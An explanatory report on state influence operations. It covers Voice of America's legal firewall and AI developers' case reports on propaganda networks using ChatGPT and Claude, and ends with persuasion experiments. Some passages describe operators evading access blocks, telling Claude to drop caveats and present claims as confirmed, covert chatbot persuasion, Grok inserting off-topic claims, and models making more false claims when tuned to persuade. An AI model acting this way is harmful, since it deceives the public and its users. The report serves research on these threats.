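Congress had given the agency $653 million for the 2026 financial year, so a lack of money alone cannot explain why, by October, Voice of America was broadcasting in only eight languages and had not resumed broadcasts in English.

On 10 November 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the firewall's main legal protection. *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director* (Katz, 2026) reports that Lake, then running the agency, had tried to dismiss Voice of America's director, Michael Abramowitz. The judges held that only the bipartisan board could approve his dismissal, and called this rule "a durable barrier against any breach of the firewall".

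The board cannot currently approve anything because Trump removed six of its seven members in 2025, leaving it without a quorum. In Reason's *Does the President's Removal Power Extend to the Voice of America?* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Adler points out that this leaves the president no practical way to replace the director. Adler expects the administration to appeal to the Supreme Court. The protection may not survive that appeal, since the Court recently confirmed the president's power to dismiss most heads of agencies.

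In a separate lawsuit, Voice of America journalists accuse the administration of restricting their reporting based on viewpoint, and the government has asked the court to dismiss the case. Keeping Abramowitz in office does not resolve that complaint, because pressure can also come through budgets, assignments and the choice of languages.

RFE/RL is in a different legal position because it is a private non-profit company that depends on a federal grant, so the government can threaten it without dismissing anyone. The agency cancelled the grant in March 2025, then withdrew the cancellation after RFE/RL sued. In November 2025 the agency stopped funding the Hungarian service, and Lake told Congress that the service's coverage undermined Trump's foreign policy. RFE/RL has nevertheless kept publishing, including stories the White House would not like. Raufoglu's report *Bipartisan US Lawmakers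 Push Back On Trump's Russia Policy* covers members of Congress who opposed Trump's decision to ease restrictions on Russian energy.

### Why domestic limits lasted longer

When the government broke an American rule, someone in the country usually had a reason to object and a way to act. Auditors could examine spending, Congress could withhold money, and a dismissed director could sue. The CIA history released by the National Archives shows how strong the reason could be. After the 1967 exposure, conservative students argued that a subsidy to a political organisation could not be divided into a part for "here" and a part for "there". They disagreed with the agency's left-wing critics about nearly everything else, but both groups thought their own government had secretly interfered in their politics.

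A state that broke an international rule answered mostly to other states, many of which were doing something similar. The Soviet Union could accuse Radio Free Europe of incitement while running stations and front organisations of its own, and the CIA was planting stories abroad even as the United States could complain about forgeries. Neither government wanted a judge who might examine its own conduct as well as its rival's.

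Making a rule part of domestic law was not enough to ensure that a government kept it. The Soviet Union banned war propaganda by national law, but no independent court or parliament could apply the ban to the Soviet government. Britain had no equivalent of Smith-Mundt, and its Information Research Department supplied material to British journalists as well as foreign ones.

The American rules also lasted because they left most foreign operations unrestricted. The Katzenbach rule and the later rules on journalists protected American institutions but left the CIA free to use foreign ones. An enforceable ban on hostile propaganda would have constrained both superpowers much more, so the survival of the domestic limits is not evidence that similar limits on foreign operations would have held.

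Judges have protected Voice of America's director and ordered the government to restore the service, whereas no international body ever managed to restore a jammed station. But the protection is weaker in practice, because a firewall only stops officials from giving orders to a newsroom. It does little for a language service that the government has shut down, and by the time a court rules, the staff and audience may have gone.

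Governments outside the old Soviet bloc are also making the non-interference argument again. *Trump administration plans $4 million for right-wing media in Europe, sources say* (Pamuk and Carsten, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the $4 million was part of at least $25 million for conservative causes in the region. The State Department says its funding promotes free speech, but some European governments had already accused Washington of interfering in their politics. No American rule prevents such grants, because the audience is foreign. The same gap affects foreign audiences who have lost a broadcaster. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Trump's nominee to run the agency that oversees Voice of America was asked to commit to resuming the broadcaster's programmes for Africa, whose listeners have no say in the decision.

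## What AI developers and investigators report about state operations

Companies that sell AI models are now among the main public sources on state influence operations. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, ban accounts that they link to such operations and publish reports on some of them. Many of the operations in their 2026 reports used methods familiar from the Cold War, such as front organisations, borrowed names and staff who did not know whom they worked for. AI made writing and translation cheaper, but most of the output still reached few readers.

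### What a developer can see

A social media company usually discovers an operation after its posts are circulating. A model developer can see it earlier, while the operators are choosing targets and drafting material, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The developer can't see what happens after the operators publish, so its investigators have to search for matching text online and rely on journalists, researchers and other companies.

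OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive. But operators often reveal who they are in what they tell the model. Iranian propaganda officials used foreign phone numbers and VPNs to hide their location and get around Anthropic's block on access from Iran, then repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation. Developers probably catch careless operators more often than careful ones, so the cases they report may not be typical.

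Both companies describe how far an operation spread with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, now an investigator at OpenAI, devised for the Brookings Institution:

| Category | How far the operation spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms |
| Three | Several platforms, with some signs of reaching real users |
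| Four | Beyond social media, into outlets such as newspapers or radio |
| Five | Public figures respond to it or repeat it |
| Six | A policy response, violence or some other concrete action |

A high rating shows that a message spread, but not that anyone believed it. The companies also rate their own cases, and they do not always do so in the same way. OpenAI uses Category Three for operations that show some sign of reaching authentic audiences. Anthropic gave the same rating to a one-person fake-news operation in Bangladesh because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence of a wider audience.

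### A radio station in the Central African Republic

In 2017, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, created and funded Radio Lengo Songo, a station in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. After Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, died in August 2023, Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, took control of his political influence network, known as Politology or "the Company". *Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon and Layan, 2026) describes 76 leaked internal documents from the network. One shows a budget of nearly $100,000 for May 2024, part of it to finance the station.

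Anthropic banned a Russian-speaking user in Bangui whom it believes to be the network's local media coordinator. The user gave Claude topics and talking points that favoured Russia and attacked France, and Claude turned them into scripts, briefings, graphics and posts. The user also told Claude to avoid the habits that make text look machine-written.

The operators also used Claude for much of their office work. It drafted contracts requiring staff to be loyal to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The operators scored employees' articles and asked Claude whom to keep and whom to dismiss. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, they relabelled the weighting in neutral terms and kept it.

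The model refused the most dangerous request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The operators attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The station had already singled out an individual in May 2024, when it published a photograph of Joseph Figueira, a Belgian-Portuguese consultant for an American aid organisation, under a headline about the arrest of an "American spy". All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026) describes the media storm that followed in the country and the region.

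Staff who signed these contracts must have known that Russia had a stake in the station, though not necessarily that an intelligence service did. Listeners heard what sounded like local journalism. Some of it also reached the national broadcaster, in exchange for places on a Russian state media training programme. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four. But the station had been on air for years before anyone there used Claude, so the rating is weak evidence of what AI added.

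Anthropic had help finding this operation. The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner had obtained two invoices from April and May 2026 for basic subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude, costing a little over €20 each. Its report *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes how email addresses on the invoices led to Politology's coordinator in the country. Media linked to the network had smeared the French embassy employee named on one of the invoices. OpenAI matched the subscriptions to a group of accounts that mostly requested translations and summaries of press coverage, requests that automatic filters tend to miss.

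### Russian state newsrooms

Anthropic banned four accounts whose users produced material for Russian state media, including the news agencies Sputnik and RIA Novosti and the television network RT. They used Claude as a sub-editor in newsrooms that already had human editors.

One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, used the model to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. Several outlets then ran the same story, making it look independently confirmed. The user also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. A contractor wrote for Sputnik's Spanish service and for a supposedly independent Telegram channel. An RT employee produced captions, headlines and voiceover scripts, at least one of which went on air.

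In one of these operations, Claude flagged claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. A human sub-editor given the same order might have remembered it and later told a journalist.

The users clearly knew whom they were working for, as did anyone who knowingly read Sputnik, but people who came across the same story on a seemingly independent channel did not. Similarly, the British Information Research Department had secretly supplied material to the openly funded BBC.

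Anthropic gave these operations no Breakout rating. The matches it found ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to the text that RT broadcast. It could not tell how much of the outlets' total output had passed through Claude, and RT's audience size would not show how many viewers noticed a caption.

### Iran's propaganda bodies

Three other accounts belonged to people working in or for Iranian state institutions: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which has cultural attachés abroad, a regional Islamic Propaganda Office based at a seminary in Mashhad, and the Bina Cultural Observatory. They used Claude mainly for planning. It helped them write doctrine manuals, design fake personas, compile databases of targets and prepare documents for ministers, including plans for the funeral of Iran's Supreme Leader.

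The cultural organisation's user wrote that the attachés' role was "not to be the narrator, but the director", which in practice meant making official messages appear to come from foreign writers or ordinary citizens. Claude reworked government bulletins into content in six languages, and the operators planned to expand to 20. During the 2026 war between Iran, the United States and Israel, one operation attributed false claims to the American research institutions Brookings, RAND and CSIS. The staff running these operations knowingly misled their audiences about where the messages came from.

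Anthropic rated this activity Category Three. The distribution it describes most clearly was through channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging app. The audience there was Persian-speaking and largely domestic, so the case is better evidence of Iranian ambitions abroad than of success there.

### Influence as a commercial service

LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, used Claude to fill about 70 fake local news sites. The company published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages and promoted them through matching accounts on X and more than 250 fake commenters. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and also rewrote real journalism, sometimes giving the same story opposite political slants for different audiences.

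The network's publishing speed helped expose it. On 11 September 2025, its sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. The network ran 318 articles on Congo, which generally supported the Congolese government. Anthropic suspected that one or more customers had an interest in the conflict, but could not identify them and found no evidence that any government had directed the work.

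Cold War fronts needed real people to be convincing, and some of those people eventually revealed what they knew. LKM's reporters were invented, so it had no unwitting employees who might become suspicious. But they attracted few readers, and Anthropic put the network in Category Two.

States can also hide behind invented organisations without hiring an agency. Anthropic linked another user with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The user built about 300 fake social media accounts, copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation for a front NGO and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Neither speech was to mention the Emirates. In its summary of trends, Anthropic describes testimony as having been delivered to the council, but in its account of the case it says it could not confirm whether the testimony reached its intended audience.

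### A research centre with unwitting staff

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes the case that most resembles the Congress for Cultural Freedom. Russian operators appeared to control the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for studying the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They ran it through an invented woman, "Mia Clark", and used ChatGPT to prepare documents that discussed hiring, paying and dismissing its staff.

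The centre's employees were real people, and OpenAI believed they had "no idea" they were working for Russians and did their research in good faith, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original work, Lautman (2026) notes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*. Like the Congress's writers, these researchers may have given the front credibility because they were sincere.

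The same operators ran cruder campaigns against Ukraine and in local politics. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Derek Johnson, 2026) describes a fake recording in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. Another recording contained a claim that Bolivia's government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government denied.

Their most successful hoax needed little more than an email. By their own account, they posed as education officials in Lima in May 2026 and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, who led a nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera, according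 to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the highest rating it had given any operation it disrupted. The breakout was real, but the politician may have needed little persuading. Nobody has shown that the story changed opinions in Peru or Poland. AI also contributed less than the rating might suggest. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material.

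Those reports were unreliable, because the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. They also claimed some activities that others had linked to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. OpenAI could not establish whether the same organisation was behind both. Africa Confidential found a similar problem in Politology's leaked files. It judged that Politology's claims to have shaped the policies of military governments in Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger were false or wildly exaggerated. CIA officers had also praised their own work when they applied to renew the Congress's funding in 1955. A secret sponsor often depends on its operators for accounts of what they achieved, and a language model makes it easier for them to write an impressive report.

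### The International Burke Institute

The International Burke Institute claimed to be an expert community based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traced its promotion to ChatGPT users who very likely worked from Russia. The users asked for posts and comments in English and told the model to hide any sign that they were Russian.

The institute used other people's names and work to appear credible. Its website listed the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky among its experts, and presented an Australian professor of food chemistry as an expert on migration. OpenAI checked 36 articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some with the wrong author. The site also published a "sovereignty index" favorable to Russia. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that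 at least three current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, appeared on the site but had never heard of the institute.

Cold War fronts also used other people's reputations, but the writers at the 1950 Berlin conference had at least agreed to attend. The Burke Institute could copy an expert's name, photograph and article without asking. This took little effort, but it also meant any of the experts could expose the deception as soon as they saw the page.

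OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Three. Typical posts had few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The company could not determine how the Russian users were connected to a few people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences. The institute disputed press coverage of the findings, and its website stayed online.

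### The campaign against American data centres

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described accounts that likely originated in China and posed as Americans. The operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They used ChatGPT to write comments and draw comic strips claiming that data centres were raising household electricity bills, then posted them on X alongside links to legitimate news stories.

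Americans were genuinely concerned about electricity prices and were already arguing about them. The deception was about who was speaking. Ladislav Bittman, the former Soviet bloc disinformation officer, had recommended the same approach.

OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own accounts, and Nimmo said he saw no sign that the campaign had succeeded. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this case because it is trying to build data centres itself, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI: 'Likely' Chinese influence operation tried to use ChatGPT* points out. A company in that position could make its critics look like dupes of Beijing. However, OpenAI did not claim that the campaign had created the opposition.

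### Distribution is still the hard part

Anthropic found that most of the content in its cases drew little or no authentic engagement. The content reached its widest real audience when state media carried it on FM, satellite and shortwave radio and on global television. Some of the low engagement was because Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience.

Owning a transmitter is not enough either. The only shortwave broadcaster in Anthropic's case studies belonged to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, not a state. The group also had satellite radio and television, yet Anthropic rated its operation only Category Two.

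An Iranian campaign in OpenAI's October report allows a more direct comparison, because the same operators used ChatGPT for two methods. They used it to polish long articles under seven fake bylines and pitch them to editors, and about a dozen outlets published almost 100 of the articles. They also used it to generate batches of social media comments, which drew few reactions. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, though that figure does not show how many people read the articles.

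The quality of the writing probably helped persuade editors. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago such an operation would have struggled much more to produce text that legitimate outlets would publish. AI may therefore be most useful to propagandists when they have to convince a human gatekeeper, because each success gives them access to an existing audience. Nimmo had earlier told Michigan Public (2024) that content is of little use without a credible way to put it in front of people.

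### American and Israeli operations

None of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report came from the United States, but this is weak evidence of American restraint. A government can run a model on its own systems, where a commercial developer's investigators cannot look. Developers may also focus on authoritarian states. OpenAI, for example, describes its work as a defence of democratic societies against "authoritarian regimes and their proxies". The best evidence on American operations comes from journalists and outside researchers.

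Reuters reported in June 2024 that the US military had used fake social media accounts, many posing as Filipinos, to discredit China's Covid-19 vaccine. The campaign began in 2020 and later spread to other regions. Any definition of an influence operation that covers the Russian cases also covers this one. It was potentially more harmful than most of them because people who believed it might have refused a vaccine, though Reuters did not establish how many did.

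*Unheard Voice* (2022), by the research firm Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, examined an earlier set of accounts that promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. Twitter and Meta had already removed the accounts, and Meta later linked its part of the network to people associated with the US military. Most posts received no more than a handful of likes or shares. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared their connection to the military. This fits the experience of Radio Free Europe, which kept most of its Polish audience after its funding became public, although the open accounts may have been popular for other reasons.

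American forces have also shown interest in generative AI. In October 2024 The Intercept reported on a procurement document in which US special operations forces sought technology for creating convincing online personas of people who do not exist. The document is not evidence that they bought or used such technology.

Israeli operations have appeared in developers' reports. In 2024 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* reports that the firm used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments and to create fake personas, and that some of its fake accounts posed as Jewish students. The *New York Times* then reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid the firm for a campaign aimed at American lawmakers, but the ministry denied this. As in the Chinese case, a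 private company ran the accounts, reportedly on a government's behalf.

In October 2025 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described a network of fake X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The network posted an AI-generated video of an Israeli strike on Tehran's Evin prison on the day of the real attack. The researchers thought an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, was most likely responsible. They inferred this from timing and by ruling out alternatives, so the attribution is less certain than one based on internal documents.

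### State media in the training data

A government can also influence what language models tell people without using a model itself. Developers train models on online text that includes articles from state-controlled media. Hannah Waight and colleagues studied the effects in a 2026 *Nature* paper and found that models gave more favourable answers about governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

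That comparison shows only a correlation, so the researchers looked more closely at China. They found text from state-coordinated media in a large training dataset. When they trained an openly available model further on such text, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more positive. Commercial models also answered questions about Chinese politics more favourably in Chinese than in English.

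The training experiment is the strongest part of the evidence because the researchers changed the training text themselves. It shows that state media can shift a model's answers, but not how much of the difference in commercial models comes from state media, since Chinese and English texts differ in many other ways. Much of the text was presumably written for domestic readers rather than to influence AI.

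State influence on a chatbot's answers could matter more than a network of fake accounts. Someone who asks a chatbot about a foreign leader is seeking out the answer, and may never learn that a ministry shaped part of it. The model's developer may not know either. Naming a sponsor, as Congress did with Radio Free Europe, is much harder when the influence comes from millions of documents mixed together.

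### What has changed since the Cold War

OpenAI wrote that its October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The Bandera story travelled from Peru to Poland, much as the Soviet AIDS story had travelled from New Delhi to Moscow, and both gained credibility because they seemed to come from somewhere else. The Russian research centre hid its sponsor from its own staff, as many CIA fronts had done.

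AI has lowered the cost of influence operations, though by less than one would expect from the price of a subscription. Leaked accounts show that Politology spent more than $7 million over ten months of 2024, and often more than $300,000 a month on placing articles. Ephrem Yalike, a Central African journalist who worked for the network, earned $50 an article, and three articles brought in more than his usual monthly salary. Text was already cheap for an operation like this. AI saves more for someone like the operator in Bangladesh, who produced at least 300 false stories without a staff.

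AI has more clearly changed how many languages an operation can cover. Radio Free Europe needed a team of exiles for each country. LKM could publish in about 20 languages from one agency, and the Iranian bodies planned for the same number without an equivalent staff of native speakers. Mistakes still give operators away when they don't use a good model. An article on the Burke Institute's website, which its operators had not written with ChatGPT, called Germany's former "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

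AI can also hold a conversation, which no radio station or magazine could do. Operators for the People's Mojahedin had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then used it to chat with that activist's contacts in Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not know AI was helping to write the replies. Researchers can use experiments to measure how persuasive such conversations are, but they cannot tell from the case reports, because nobody recorded what the contacts believed before and after.

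### Exposure by private companies

In 1967 a magazine exposed the CIA's student operation, and in the 1980s American officials traced the AIDS story. Today the first people to notice an operation may work for the company whose product it uses. Their reports can expose it within months instead of decades, and can lead to other investigations. Meta removed related accounts after OpenAI shared what it knew about the Burke Institute, and a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a campaign in Kenya.

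AI companies choose what to publish. Anthropic states that its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones, so nobody can use them to estimate how common state operations are or what share of them fail. Outsiders also usually cannot inspect the conversations behind an attribution. In 2024 Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, warned in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* against reading too much into a single OpenAI report. That warning still applies, although OpenAI has now exposed 30 operations. Brandt, who used to direct the US intelligence community's centre on foreign influence, wants AI companies to report regularly, as social media companies already do. Regular reports would make trends easier to see, but companies would still decide which governments to name.

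Developers also cannot see how people use models on private machines. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese programme of "cyber special operations" whose strategy emphasised Chinese models that operators could run locally. If careful states move to such models, the published cases will increasingly come from less careful states, and a fall in reported operations could reflect better concealment rather than less activity.

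A developer's main sanction is to close the account, which operators can often replace easily. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. During the Cold War, exposure changed a sponsor's conduct mainly when someone else could withhold money or cooperation. An AI company can withhold only its own product and has no power over the ministry or intelligence service that gives the orders.

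## What randomised experiments show about AI persuasion and labels

Researchers test whether AI changes people's minds by randomly assigning participants to a persuasive chatbot or an ordinary one and comparing their opinions afterwards. One conversation about a policy typically moves opinion by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and AI has outperformed skilled human persuaders. But most of the effect fades within months, and people seldom start such conversations on their own. Labelling a text as AI-written has little effect on how persuasive it is, and people often don't notice labels that name a government.

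### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest set of experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with statements about one of 707 political issues. Most then exchanged typed messages with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. People could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted nine minutes.

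A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, the most of any unmodified model. A 200-word message by an earlier version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with that version moved it about 3 points more.

The researchers also tested eight persuasion strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

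Small models became considerably more persuasive when the researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would work best, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A government could use this method on its own computers.

Effects also depend on the subject. Most people have no firm view on most of the 707 policy issues, but they usually have one on a presidential candidate. In American trials described in PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a six-minute chat moved support for candidates by nearly 4 points, which is still a lot by the standards of political campaigns. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models outperformed standard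 campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people.

### The cost in accuracy

Instructing the most persuasive models to use facts made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with an AI fact-checker whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, and it rated 81% of the claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% with this instruction and 78% without it. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the instruction lowered accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

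By one estimate, an AI system that combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions tested would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. But almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16%.

The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. The false claims probably arose because a model that produces as many facts as it can gets more of them wrong. But a sponsor who cares only about results would still have little reason to prevent false claims, because they did not make the models noticeably less persuasive either.

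### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models against people who argue for sport or for a living. They matched each participant at random with a human or an AI partner and did not say which it was. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. In the first three of their four experiments, the conversations covered ten British policy issues:

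| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even with this help, no individual reliably beat the AI's average.

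The AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. It produced an average of 294 words almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it only tied with the coached group. These limits also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, so the test cannot separate the effects of speed, length and content. The lead might be smaller in speech, where listeners cannot take in 300 words at once.

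Participants were poor at spotting falsehoods. Whether they felt a persuader had lied had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Unlike Radio Free Europe, a chatbot that talks to a stranger once has little reputation for accuracy to protect.

AI could also change what people did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Because so little money was at stake, this result may not carry over to votes or protests.

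#### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policies answered. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on their giving.

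Remarkably, one short conversation still had a measurable effect so much later, which makes it less likely that participants were only saying what the researchers wanted to hear. But a sponsor who wanted to keep opinion 13 points higher would probably have to keep talking to people, as the Cold War stations did by broadcasting every day.

### Hidden persuasion in everyday use

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to read political arguments and reply to them. Outside a survey, either the user or the chatbot has to raise the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much difference this makes.

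The researchers built a chatbot service with common features such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end, each person in one of these groups had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

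The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. When the researchers treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a referendum vote, the hidden campaign moved the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point figure is very uncertain, ranging from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. It also comes from only part of the 3,160 participants, about 1,150 of whom were in the hidden-persuasion group and completed the final survey.

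The hidden campaign was hampered partly because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. The hidden arguments were also short. Sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open campaign.

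Timing probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many of the hidden arguments were weeks old when their effect was measured. In a separate test on the same platform, a chatbot that praised social media moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and about 60% of that remained three weeks later. If the open conversation about basic income had faded at the same rate, its effect would have been about 0.22, still more than six times that of the hidden campaign.

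Users in the hidden-persuasion group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company or government that pushed harder would risk losing its audience. A much less subtle case occurred in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

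People in the open conversation could easily see that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it still changed their views. This is encouraging for anyone who thinks a state should persuade openly, but participants had no reason to think that a government was behind the chatbot.

### Why reach matters as much as persuasive power

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, because people have to receive a message before they can accept it. The effect on a whole population depends on both:

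average shift = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

Suppose that a foreign radio station reaches 25% of a country's adults, about the share of Soviet adults who heard Western radio in a typical week. Suppose also that a government's chatbot reaches one adult in ten thousand, but is 25 times as persuasive. The effects in this example are invented:

| | Radio station | Chatbot |
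|---|---|---|
| Share of adults reached | 25% | 0.01% |
| Average effect on those reached | 0.4 points | 10 points |
| Average shift among all adults | 0.1 points | 0.001 points |

The station has 100 times the chatbot's effect on the country. The chatbot would match the station if it reached 1% of adults with the same 10-point effect. Making it more persuasive could not close the gap alone, because it would have to move each user by 1,000 points on a 100-point scale.

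The formula also helps explain the hidden campaign's weak result. Being in that group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, and Velez and colleagues estimate that hearing it moved those people by 0.068 standard deviations. The product is about 0.035, which matches the overall result. If the hidden arguments had been as persuasive as the open conversation, the overall effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. Limited reach therefore roughly halved the effect, and the weaker arguments reduced it by another factor of five.

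Most state operations that AI developers have reported reached few real readers, so they resemble the chatbot in the example. A government that could steer a popular chatbot's answers would start with a far larger audience, but only some users would ask about the relevant subject. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 6% concerned politics and social issues overall, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

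A national average can also obscure important local effects. Ten thousand people spread across a country will rarely decide an election, but the same number might decide a close local one.

### Labels that say AI wrote the message

One proposed safeguard is to tell people when AI wrote what they are reading. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested such labels with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Everyone read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

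The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no detectable difference. Support was 0.1 points higher with the AI label than with no label, with a range from 1.7 points lower to 2.0 points higher. The label could therefore have removed at most about a fifth of the persuasive effect. It also did not change people's ratings of the message's accuracy or their willingness to share it. Almost 95% of those shown the AI label believed that AI was the author, so readers had not simply ignored it.

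The researchers chose topics on which few people had strong views, and corrected factual errors in the messages. They also described the AI as an expert, which may have made the label sound like a recommendation. Older participants did respond less well to the AI label than to the human one.

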